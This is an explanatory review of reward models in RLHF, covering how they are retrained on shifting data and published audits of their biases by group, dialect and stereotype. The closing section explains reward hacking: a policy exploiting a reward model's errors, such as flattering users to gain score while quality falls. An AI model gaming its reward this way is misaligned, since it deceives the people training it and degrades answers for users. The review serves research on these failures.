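# Fairness and robustness of reward models that are retrained on changing data

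## What a reward model is and why it is retrained

A reward model is a learned scorer that stands in for human judgement when developers train an AI system. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to predict which responses people prefer. The system being trained, called the policy, writes far more responses than people could read, so people judge only a sample. The reward model learns from their judgements, and its scores guide the rest of the training. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers can do without a reward model on tasks where a program can check the answer. Open-ended tasks have no such check, and reward models trained on preferences remain attractive for them, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026).

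Reward models become outdated as the policy starts to write differently, users ask new questions, tastes change, and the company hires different annotators. Developers respond by collecting new judgements and retraining the model. The usual training objective has no term for how well the model serves any particular group of people, so retraining can improve the average while leaving some group worse off. Following one judgement through the process is the easiest way to see how this can happen.

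### From one choice to a change in the policy

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, describes a typical set-up. An annotator writes a prompt, reads a response from each of two variants of the model and picks the better one. The annotator also rates how much better it is, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". The prompt, the two responses and the label form a preference pair.

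The reward model begins as a copy of the chat model. Developers swap the part that predicts the next word for one that outputs a single score, $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and response $y$. To tie scores to choices they mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

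where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. With $y_w$ for the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ for the other, training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected response scores 0.7. The margin is 0.5, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 62%, and the loss is 0.47. How strongly a training step widens the margin depends on the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the margin, which is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 0.97 and the gradient's size would be 0.62. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute almost nothing to the update.

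If 70 of 100 annotators prefer the first of two responses, the loss is lowest when the reward model scores that response about 0.85 higher than the second, because $\sigma(0.85)\approx 0.7$. The 30 annotators who disagree affect only the size of this margin.

Next comes the policy. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

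The second term is a charge for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage. KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the two sets of probabilities have moved apart, and $\beta$ sets the price. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the charge: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and without a restraint the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The best policy has an exact form:

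$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, rewrite the objective for one prompt as $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy has no influence on the first part, and the second part reaches its best value, zero, exactly when $\pi=\pi^*$.

In the 70–30 split, suppose the reference policy writes the two responses equally often. With $\beta=1$, the best policy favours the first by 7 to 3, the same as the annotators. With $\beta=0.5$, the odds are about 5 to 1. With $\beta=0.1$, they are about 4,800 to 1, so the policy almost never writes the response that 30 people preferred.

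In practice the penalty is often small. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) set its coefficient at 0.001 and noted that the penalty might be unnecessary. The November 2026 recipe in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* has no such penalty, though its tool-use reward, at least, comes from task criteria rather than a preference model. Real training also stops well short of the optimum, so the formula is a better guide to the direction in which scores push a policy than to where the policy ends up.

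### What the loss leaves open

Adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt does not change the margins between those responses, the predicted probabilities or the loss. It does not change the best policy either, because the factor $e^{100/\beta}$ appears in both the numerator and $Z(x)$ and cancels. The same holds for any constant $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, as Rafailov and colleagues state in two lemmas. The Bradley-Terry loss therefore fixes the margins between responses to the same prompt, but not how scores compare across prompts.

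*ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that scores are comparable only between items that similar training comparisons connect. If annotators compare code with code and essays with essays, but never code with essays, a higher score for an essay than for a piece of code has no basis in those comparisons.

Developers still compare scores across prompts, which can mislead them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta retrained its social chatbots through 15 versions. The team wanted difficult prompts for training and considered choosing those with the lowest average score. But longer conversations scored systematically lower whatever their difficulty, so this rule over-represented roleplay and romantic chats fourfold. The team instead chose prompts whose responses varied most in score, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores does not change how much they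 vary.

However, the per-prompt constants do carry some information about quality. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled responses to many prompts and kept the top-scoring 30%. They then selected again after subtracting from each score the average score of separate reference responses to the same prompt, which leaves every within-prompt ranking intact. The average helpfulness of the selected set fell for all six reward models in the main test, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.15 to 0.33 for the three models trained only on pairwise preferences, even though their loss does not constrain the constants. A retrained model may therefore lose this information.

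This matters for fairness because groups of people often ask about different things. A difference in average score between two groups' conversations may come entirely from the constants. It would then have no effect on a policy trained prompt by prompt, and it could appear or vanish at the next retraining without any change in rankings. Retraining can also change the rankings. In the same experiments, retrainings of one small reward model under one configuration ordered 15 to 19% of within-prompt pairs differently from each other, which gives some idea of how much two versions can differ even when nothing in the world has changed.

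### One retraining round

A retraining round is one cycle of collecting feedback, updating the reward model and training the policy against it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) set out this cycle as an algorithm in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The latest policy writes two responses to each prompt, and a labeller picks one. Developers combine the new pairs with those from earlier rounds, train a reward model on all of them and train the policy against that model. The next round starts with the new policy.

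Reward models are retrained mainly because policy training moves the responses away from those the reward model has seen. *Llama 2* states that accuracy "can quickly degrade" on the new responses, so Meta collected preference pairs in weekly batches using its latest models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a second reason. Its reward models were least reliable at high scores, where they had few examples, and only an improved policy could supply more. Because a trained policy also writes less varied responses, the team showed annotators responses from several snapshots of the policy at once.

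A production round involves choices that the algorithm doesn't specify. Nie and colleagues describe how the team at Meta filters logged conversations for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicate prompts and limits each chatbot character to 3% of the sample. The team also adjusts the mix of languages and regions to match either real traffic or a target. These quotas affect whose conversations are used to train the next reward model. Annotators then rank responses, and separate models learn from users' behaviour, such as whether they continue the conversation. After training, the team tests a candidate model offline and in a one-week trial on randomly chosen users.

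Developers can update the reward model in several ways:

- They can train from scratch on pooled data. Wolf and colleagues restart from the same base model each round and compare three data sets: the newest pairs only, all pairs so far, and a fixed-size sample from every round. Pooling everything keeps the old evidence in play, but its cost grows with each round. Meta also trained each version on all the batches collected up to that date.
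- They can continue training the previous reward model on new feedback. This is cheaper, at the risk that lessons from older labels fade once those labels drop out of the training data. *LLM-Auction* (2025), on advertising inside chatbot answers, shows the rhythm: freeze the policy, collect user reactions to it, update the reward model, then update the policy.
- They can update the scorer while the policy is training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, do this with an auxiliary scorer that grades written critiques, because its accuracy slips as the critiques change.

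Wolf and colleagues' experiments on repeated rounds of retraining use a larger, fixed reward model in place of human labellers and take their prompts from one data set, so only the responses change in kind from round to round. The experiments can therefore show how retraining copes with a changing policy, but not how it copes with changing tastes or a changing workforce.

Reward models depend on the policy partly because they give each response a single score. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) compares them with preference models, which take both responses together and output the probability that one beats the other. Single scores cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the best-fitting scores depend on how often each response appeared in training. An ideal preference model does not have this dependence, but according to the same paper, one trained on limited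 data still has some, because it will be less accurate on kinds of response that were rare in its training data.

### Scalar scorers and generative judges

The models described so far are scalar reward models, which output a single number after one pass through the network. A generative judge is a language model that writes out an assessment before it gives a verdict. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on Nvidia models, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them.

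Both scalar reward models and generative judges were in use in 2026. In February, *Open Rubric System* (2026) still described scalar models as the standard in RLHF, and Meta's chatbots relied on them. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large Chinese model, combines both kinds with fixed rules. It finds that scalar models are efficient and steady but easier for a policy to exploit, while generative judges are harder to exploit but noisier. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) abandons scalar models and uses the policy itself as the judge, guided by written criteria. Training improves the policy's writing and judging together, so every policy update also updates the scorer.

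Accuracy alone does not settle whether scalar or generative reward models are better. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several works in which generative judges generalise better to new material. On *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test on long texts, scalar models take most of the top places overall, but on mathematical reasoning generative models exceed 90% while most scalar models score roughly 70%. Some generative judges favour whichever response comes first, so *LegalRewardBench* (2026) presents each pair in both orders and averages the results. Wang and colleagues found that 20 to 30% of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, so a judge's explanation is weak evidence of why it ranked one response higher.

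Only models trained on pairs have the gap in the Bradley-Terry loss. The fairness measures below apply to either kind of model, but a judge that gives only a verdict has no margin to examine.

### Four ways the data can change

Behind each preference pair stand a prompt, two responses, and a person with a preference. Any of these can change between rounds.

- Response shift is a change in the responses, caused by changes in the policy. A cooking assistant that used to answer in a paragraph now answers in long numbered lists, of which the reward model has seen few.
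- Prompt shift is a change in what users ask. A homework helper gets algebra questions in May and questions about holiday jobs in July.
- Preference drift is a change over time in which responses the same people prefer. Users who once liked a chatbot's cheerful emojis grow tired of them.
- Feedback-pool shift is a change in who supplies the labels or ratings. A company moves its annotation work from a firm in Manila to one in Nairobi, and nobody's taste changes, but the labels do.

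A change in the mix of annotators is easy to confuse with a change in their preferences. Suppose 80% of group A and 40% of group B prefer the shorter of two responses. With equal numbers of annotators from each group, 60% of labels favour the shorter one. That figure drops to 50% if group A's share of the annotators falls to a quarter, or if the groups stay equal and group A's preference weakens from 80% to 60%. The pooled labels are the same in both cases, so only a record of who gave each label can distinguish them.

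Judgments about how much a change of annotators matters in practice rest partly on inference. *Llama 2* reports that data from different annotation platforms and vendors led to markedly different model performance, but those data were example answers for the policy to imitate, not labels for a reward model.

### Measuring fairness and robustness

The group accuracy gap is the difference between two groups of users in how often the reward model agrees with the group's own preferences. Measuring it requires preference pairs labelled by members of each group. For each group, one calculates the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the group's preferred response higher, then subtracts one share from the other.

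The score gap is the difference in average score between texts associated with two groups of people. A text is associated with a group if it is about people in that group or reflects their way of writing. When the texts answer different prompts, the per-prompt constants also affect the gap, so it is most informative when all the texts answer the same prompts.

A counterfactual test changes only a group marker, such as a name or a pronoun, and compares the scores before and after. If the marker is in the response and the prompt stays the same, the difference in score is a margin, which directly affects what the policy learns. If the marker is in the prompt, the edit creates a new prompt with its own constant, so a difference in raw score may have no effect on the policy. It is then sounder to check whether the margin between two fixed responses changes.

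A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, as three invented reward models show:

| Reward model | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Group accuracy gap | Score gap | Score change when only the marker changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 75% | 75% | 0 points | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 0 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 75% | 75% | 0 points | 0 | 0.3 |

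Model 1 agrees equally often with both groups and ignores names. Its score gap arises because group B's texts answer prompts with lower constants. The gap is harmless in ordinary policy training but harmful if someone uses the raw scores to decide which texts to keep. Model 2 also ignores names, but it rewards brevity, which only group A's members like. Model 3 subtracts 0.3 from the score of any response that contains a group B name. This penalty doesn't appear in the average scores because the group B texts in the sample happen to be better by the same 0.3. It doesn't appear in the accuracy because the test pairs rarely differ in the names they contain. It would show in policy training, where a margin of 0.3 at $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds between two responses by about 20.

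Disagreement among annotators can also distort accuracy figures. Nie and colleagues had three annotators label the same pairs. Training raised a scalar reward model's accuracy from 59.0% to at most 60.2% when judged against one randomly chosen label per pair, but from 66.8% to about 71% on pairs where all three annotators agreed. The disagreement had hidden most of the improvement. The same effect could produce an accuracy gap between groups even if the model has no fault. If members of group A side with their own group's majority 85% of the time and members of group B only 70%, even the best scorer that gives everyone in a group the same ranking would be 15 points less accurate for B. Comparing groups therefore requires an estimate of how much the members of each group agree with one another.

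Papers use these names differently. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) defines three measures for reward models. Its "demographic parity" compares, across groups, the average probability that the model gives to the response people preferred, so it is a smooth version of the group accuracy gap. Its "equalised odds" makes the same comparison separately for pairs the model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks wrongly. Its "counterfactual fairness" compares groups within each level of a permitted attribute, such as age or education. This measure does not involve editing any text, so a model could satisfy it and still fail a test that swaps names.

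Finally, robustness means staying accurate under the four shifts. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a fully robust model as one that would agree with people even on dialogues quite unlike its training data, a standard its own models are not expected to meet. This description fits response shift and prompt shift, where a model that has learned the right general pattern can stay accurate without new labels. Preference drift is different because the correct answer itself has changed, and a model with fixed weights cannot adjust to that. Under feedback-pool shift, it is hard to say whose agreement counts. If the users are the same people as before, a reward model that closely follows its new annotators may move away from the users' preferences even as its accuracy on the new labels rises.

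## How current reward models treat different groups

Most published audits test a single version of a reward model. They show roughly how large the gaps between groups are before any drift, but they cannot show how retraining affects a group. They mostly cover open models, because outsiders cannot run companies' private reward models.

### Whose preferences the scores match

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring the group accuracy gap directly. The study used PRISM, a data set in which more than 1,500 people around the world talked with language models, rated the responses and described themselves in a survey. It split each person's ratings into preference pairs and counted how often nine reward models ranked a pair the same way as its rater. For each of nine attributes, it took the difference between the groups with the highest and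 lowest agreement.

| Attribute | Widest gap between groups, lowest to highest of nine models (points) | Models with p below 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 |
| Marital status | 2.0 to 7.3 | 7 |
| Education | 2.5 to 6.0 | 2 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 4 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 | 8 |
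| Employment | 1.3 to 5.3 | 8 |

Li and colleagues single out location, ethnicity and religion as the most critical attributes. But the widest gap between any two groups tends to grow with the number of groups, and small groups give noisy averages. The audit has ten religious categories and only three genders, so religion would probably show the wider gap even if the models treated everyone alike. The p-values partly help to separate real gaps from noise. For example, gaps of up to 6 points between education levels were significant for only two models. But the test counts pairs, and one person supplies many of them, so the p-values understate the uncertainty. The agreement rate is also not adjusted for how much the members of a group agree with one another, which could account for part of each gap.

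Two of the audited models, RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7B, start from the same base model but learned from different preference data. RM-Mistral-7B has a religion gap of 14.9 points and a location gap of 8.1, while Eurus-RM-7B has gaps of 9.9 and 5.1. If the data explain the difference, as Li and colleagues think, then retraining can change a gap by several points even if only the data change.

The same team also had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, then compared the groups' average reward scores. The questions were the same for every group, so the per-prompt constants should cancel. Answers written as a non-religious person averaged −6.33, and those written as a Buddhist averaged −7.23. Answers written as a non-binary person averaged −6.02, compared with −5.57 for a man and −5.47 for a woman. These averages show how a reward model scores GPT-4o's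 portrayal of each group, which may be a caricature.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) studied opinions instead of ratings. Its main data set, OpinionQA, has 493 survey questions with answers from 60 demographic groups in the United States. Elle scored every possible answer to a question with a reward model, converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the percentage of each group that chose each answer. An alignment of 1 means the two sets of percentages match exactly. The study covered seven models, most tested in the third quarter of 2024, so they are now old.

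Alignment depended more on the model than on the group. In Elle's similar comparison on PRISM, models' alignment with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But the best- and worst-matched groups were mostly the same across models. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67 over all groups, 0.91 among income groups and 0.83 among political parties, but only 0.3 among ethnic groups. Alignment was highest for Southerners with less formal education.

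The order of the groups is probably more reliable evidence than the alignment levels. Doubling every score would change the percentages but none of the rankings, so a model whose scores are close together can look moderately aligned with every group.

Elle also tried to correct the mismatch by prompting. Each prompt gave a short biography, told the model to answer as a member of a group, or included a survey question and answer that revealed the person's group. The effects were very small (0.086, 0.148 and 0.064), and most models matched the target group better without the extra text. On a stereotype test, the prompts made two models more likely to score the stereotype higher and one less likely. Telling a reward model who the user is does not seem to be an easy substitute for retraining it, at least for models of that generation.

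### Dialect

People can reveal their dialect through how they write, even when they don't describe themselves. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada, with its own grammar and sound patterns. They took 1,843 labelled pairs from RewardBench, a widely used test set for reward models, and rewrote the prompts and responses in African American Language, using rules for grammar and for spellings that reflect pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

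All 17 models ranked fewer pairs correctly after the rewriting. Accuracy fell by 4 points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In the original version of the PIN example, one model gave the higher score to a refusal, but after the rewriting it gave the higher score to a reply that disclosed the number.

The labels came with the original pairs, and nobody asked speakers of African American Language which responses they preferred, so the drop is not quite a gap in accuracy between groups. The rewritten text is also a little unnatural, and some of the drop may come from that rather than from the dialect. In an earlier validation, linguistics students who speak the dialect rated the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

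The evidence that reward models penalize African American Language in general is weaker. Mire and colleagues compared scores for the same text in African American Language and mainstream English. On the machine-rewritten responses, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly from Twitter, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no significant difference. Neither data set is ideal. The human-written texts, for example, had no prompts, and reward models rarely score text without one.

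*The Dialect Tax* (2026) also found no uniform penalty. Eight of its ten reward models gave significantly different average scores to paired texts in standard English and African American English, but for every model the direction of the gap changed with the task. The gap also depended on the starting model. In reward models from one developer, AI2, it averaged 0.41 in favour of standard English with a base Llama 8B model, and 0.19 in favour of African American English after instruction tuning. A developer who keeps the same preference data and changes only the starting checkpoint could therefore reverse the gap unintentionally.

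In their last test, which is the most relevant to a policy, Mire and colleagues gave the models prompts in African American Language and compared the scores for replies in that dialect and in mainstream English. All 17 models scored the mainstream reply higher, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. Both replies answer the same prompt, so training on this margin would push a policy towards answering in mainstream English. It is less clear whether users would mind. Mire and colleagues cite Finch and others (2025), who found that speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less desirable than one that used standard English.

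### When only a group marker changes

Some audits change only a few words that name a group. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) uses short demographic prefixes to test reward models trained on several open data sets. Racial and gender bias appeared with every architecture, which suggests that the data sets are the source.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tests a more recent model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. It samples 16 responses per prompt, swaps the demographic attribute in the prompt, and scores each response under both versions. The model gave systematically higher scores when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. This is less serious than it sounds, because a constant added to all of a prompt's scores cancels out in ordinary policy training.

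However, the same paper reports a second effect that does not cancel out. The reward model gives higher scores to responses written for the version of the prompt it is scoring. A policy can therefore get a higher reward by tailoring its answers to the race or gender in the prompt.

Markers in the response affect margins directly. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reward models by scoring every token in their vocabularies as a reply to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. References to some identity groups, including Black people, Jews and gay people, scored systematically low. In one small model, "blacks" scored −9.25, close to "killers" at −9.31, while the top words scored above 4. The team suspects this is a side effect of training for harmlessness. That would make sense if these words appear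 mostly in hateful responses that annotators rejected, because the model could then learn to penalise the words too. One-word replies are unusual, though, so the size of the penalty in a full answer is unknown.

### Are better reward models fairer?

If more accurate reward models were also fairer, a developer could retrain for accuracy and expect the gaps between groups to shrink. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) argues for something close to this. The study treated eight academic fields, such as physics and economics, as occupational groups and collected 2,000 paper titles and abstracts from each. Each prompt gave a title and asked for an abstract, and the response was the paper's real abstract. Eight reward models scored all 16,000 responses.

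Average scores differed between fields for every model, and between 23 and 26 of the 28 pairs of fields differed significantly, depending on the model. The F-statistic ranged from 70 to 518. It compares the variation between group averages with the variation inside groups, and is about 1 when the groups do not differ. With this many texts, even modest differences produce a large F. The published values imply that the field explains about 3% of the variation in scores for the model with the lowest F and 18% for the model with the highest.

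The design has deeper problems as a test of fairness:

- An academic field is a weak stand-in for a demographic group. Physicists and economists differ in what they write about, but the study says nothing about race, gender, age or income.
- Song and colleagues assume that the abstracts are equally good in every field, on the grounds that experts wrote them all. If one field writes clearer abstracts, an accurate reward model should score them higher.
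- Every abstract answers a different prompt, so the differences could lie entirely in the per-prompt constants and have no effect on a policy trained prompt by prompt.

The claim that better models are fairer is based on a different measure. Song and colleagues divided the largest gap between fields by the model's average score, and the top two models on RewardBench had the smallest ratios, 12% and 10%. This ratio depends on where a model's scores are centred. If field averages run from 1 to 2 around a mean of 1.5, the ratio is 67%. Adding 10 to every score lowers the ratio to below 9% without changing any ranking. One model in the study has a ratio of −112%, although the size of a gap can't be negative.

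The F-statistic does not have this flaw, but its results are less clear. The top-ranked model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, has the second-highest F, at 428. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between a better leaderboard place and a lower F is about 0.45, which could easily be due to chance. Without Nemotron, it rises to about 0.93. Among the smaller models, then, higher-ranked ones may really tend to have a lower F, but this is not much use to a developer trying to build the best model, because the top-ranked model doesn't fit the pattern.

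*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) provides a better test because it compares responses to the same prompt. It uses StereoSet, a collection of short contexts, each with one continuation that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. For each model, the paper reports how often the anti-stereotypical continuation scored higher, expressed as log-odds. Zero means an even split, and a negative number means the stereotypical continuation scored higher more often.

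The averages looked reassuring. Of five leading models that the pair studied in depth, four had overall values between −0.04 and −0.21. But the averages hid opposite biases, as the results for Skywork-8B show (the percentages follow from the log-odds):

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Log-odds | Anti-stereotype scored higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | 976 | +0.289 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | +0.416 | 60% |
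| Profession | 827 | −0.315 | 42% |
| Gender | 242 | −0.560 | 36% |
| All pairs | 2,123 | −0.037 | 49% |

The religion figure is based on few pairs and could be due to chance. The other three are too large to be due to chance, and they nearly cancel out. The total also depends on the mix of pairs in the test. If the test had as many gender pairs as race pairs, the same model would look clearly biased. A retrained version could become worse on gender and better on race while its average stayed at zero, so a developer who tracks only the average would miss both changes.

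Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared bias with RewardBench scores across 24 models. Higher-scoring models tended to avoid racial stereotypes more (a correlation of 0.56) and religious stereotypes more (0.52). They may have avoided gender stereotypes slightly less (−0.37, with a p-value of 0.07).

Eleven of the 24 models are policies trained directly on preference pairs, which have only an implicit reward. They cluster near zero on gender stereotypes, which produces the negative gender correlation. Among the 13 dedicated reward models, the gender correlation is 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero, while those for race and religion rise to 0.73 and 0.70. But the race and religion correlations come from differences between families of base models, and within a family they are only −0.06 and −0.01. A developer who retrains on the same base model stays within a family, so the audit gives no reason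 to expect a higher benchmark score to bring fewer stereotypes.

Model size does not reliably predict the gaps between groups either. Li and colleagues noticed that larger models tended to have smaller gaps, but warned that the models also differed in their training data. Their largest model, at 27 billion parameters, has the smallest gaps for age and ethnicity but the widest for religion.

Better models may well be fairer in some respects, but each kind of bias has to be checked separately, and any one test can be misleading. Ghazaryan and Dönmez ran a second gender test, WinoGender, which changes only the pronoun in a sentence about someone's job. ArmoRM-8B was almost perfectly neutral on this test, at 0.033, but on StereoSet it had the strongest lean towards gender stereotypes of the five models, at −0.687. Prompt wording also affected the results. Skywork-8B's lean towards male pronouns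 shrank from −1.012 to −0.440 when the prompt explicitly asked the model to complete the sentence.

A reward model can also score well on a stereotype test by preferring irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B looked best of the five models on StereoSet, but in 56% of cases it scored an irrelevant sentence above a coherent stereotypical one. It may have learned to avoid anything near a sensitive topic. With an explicit instruction to continue the text, it behaved like the other four models and lost its apparent advantage.

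In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five language models, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect they measured. They did not test reward models, but the same caution applies. Two versions of a reward model should be given exactly the same test, including the template, before anyone attributes a change in the result to a change in the model.

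### Where the gaps may come from

A reward model is built from a language model and inherits some of its leanings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models trained from Llama and from Google's open Gemma models on identical preference data with identical settings. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher, while the Gemma versions favoured words about love and relationships. The difference was widest at the start of training. With about 77,000 preference pairs, it narrowed for the first third of training, then levelled off without closing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs, and reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. These results concern values rather than the treatment of groups, so extending them to demographic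 gaps is an inference. *The Dialect Tax* gives it some support, since the dialect gap it reports also changed with the starting model.

Another possible cause is who labels the data. Li and colleagues think that the gaps by location and ethnicity reflect where annotation work happens, and that gender gaps are smaller because the workforce is more gender-balanced. This is plausible but still a guess, because developers rarely document who labelled their data.

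The most complete evidence on labellers concerns images. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, people gave higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, even when the instructions asked about image quality. The effect was stronger when the instructions asked for aesthetic preference.

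The team then edited 40 facial features one at a time and scored the results with five reward models trained on human preferences. For four of them, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score, between 0.49 and 0.68. The exception was ImageReward, at 0.30, whose annotation instructions stressed fidelity, harmlessness and a match with the text. Two scorers trained without human preferences showed no such pattern. Attractiveness is not a demographic group, but it is related to some. For one of the models, looking young had the second-strongest correlation with the score. The people in the study were not the ones who labelled the training data, and a single exception is weak evidence about the effect of instructions. Still, developers change the wording of annotation guides between rounds, and these results suggest that such changes may affect the size of a bias.

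The selection of preference pairs can create a gap between groups even if the labellers make no mistakes. Mire and colleagues ran a dialect classifier over the preference data for their models and found little African American Language in it. A reward model that has seen few examples of a dialect has had little chance to learn which differences between responses matter in that dialect. They offer this as only a partial explanation of the accuracy drop, and they did not test it by adding data. The audits also do not show how much each source contributes to the gap, because the open models differ in base model, labellers and pairs.

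### From scores to what the policy produces

A gap in the scores is a problem mainly if it affects the outputs, and the strongest evidence that it can comes from image generation. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on sets of images that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. HPS and ImageReward, two reward models trained on human rankings, scored images of White people highest even when the caption was an unflattering word such as "dishonest", which suggests a general preference rather than a positive stereotype. When the caption named an occupation, the reward models tended to give higher scores to images showing the gender that holds most of those jobs in US employment statistics.

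In separate experiments, the team used the reward scores to steer the image generator. The generator turns random noise into a picture, and different noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. For the prompt "a photo of a doctor", the team searched for noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman, then adjusted it step by step to raise the reward score. The prompt didn't mention race, so raising an unbiased quality score should have had little effect on the person's race. With HPS, 89% of the images of non-White people turned into images of White people, compared with 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP, a general model for matching images to text. Images of White people stayed as they were. When the team lowered the scores instead, people of other races mostly kept their appearance.

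Raising the score from PickScore, another model trained on human choices, also increased the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual, by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Mannering and colleagues found a related shift in attractiveness. Image generation guided by preference models drifted towards younger, more feminine faces, sometimes even when the prompt explicitly asked for unattractive ones.

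These experiments show that optimisation can turn a modest difference in scores into a large difference in outputs. They do not show what happens in a full training run, because Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted the noise for one picture at a time and did not change the generator's weights. They also sorted faces by race using CLIP, which is one of the scorers with a racial skew, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact percentages.

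The evidence that biased scores affect the policy is less complete for text. Mire, Li, Elle, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez all measured reward model scores but did not train a policy against the models they audited. Ryan and colleagues (2024), whom both Mire and Li cite, compared language models before and after preference training and found that the benefits differed between English dialects and between parts of the world. One would expect this if biased scores affect the policy, but comparing finished models cannot separate the reward model's effect from that of the other training steps.

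## How accuracy falls as the policy changes, and what retraining restores

The audits above scored fixed collections of text. During training, the text changes because the policy learns to write whatever scores well. This response shift can make a reward model less accurate even if its weights and people's preferences stay the same.

### How a policy finds a reward model's mistakes

Suppose 1% of a policy's responses open by flattering the user. People are indifferent to the flattery, but the reward model scores these responses 2 points too high. In about 2% of randomly drawn pairs, exactly one response opens with flattery, so only about 20 of 1,000 preference pairs could help correct the error. For the same reason, the error barely affects the reward model's accuracy on a test set from the same policy.

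If policy training reaches the optimum, it then multiplies the odds of a flattering opening by $e^{2/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.5$ that factor is about 55, and the share of flattering responses rises from 1% to 36%. With $\beta=0.25$ the share rises to 97%. The average score goes up although the responses are no better. If people mildly dislike flattery, quality falls while the score rises, which is called overoptimisation.

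By the same arithmetic, when 36% of responses flatter the user, about 46% of random pairs contain one response that does and one that doesn't. A new batch of 1,000 labelled pairs now has roughly 460 that are relevant to the mistake, so retraining the reward model can easily correct it. The new reward model will have rare mistakes of its own, though, which training the next policy can exploit.

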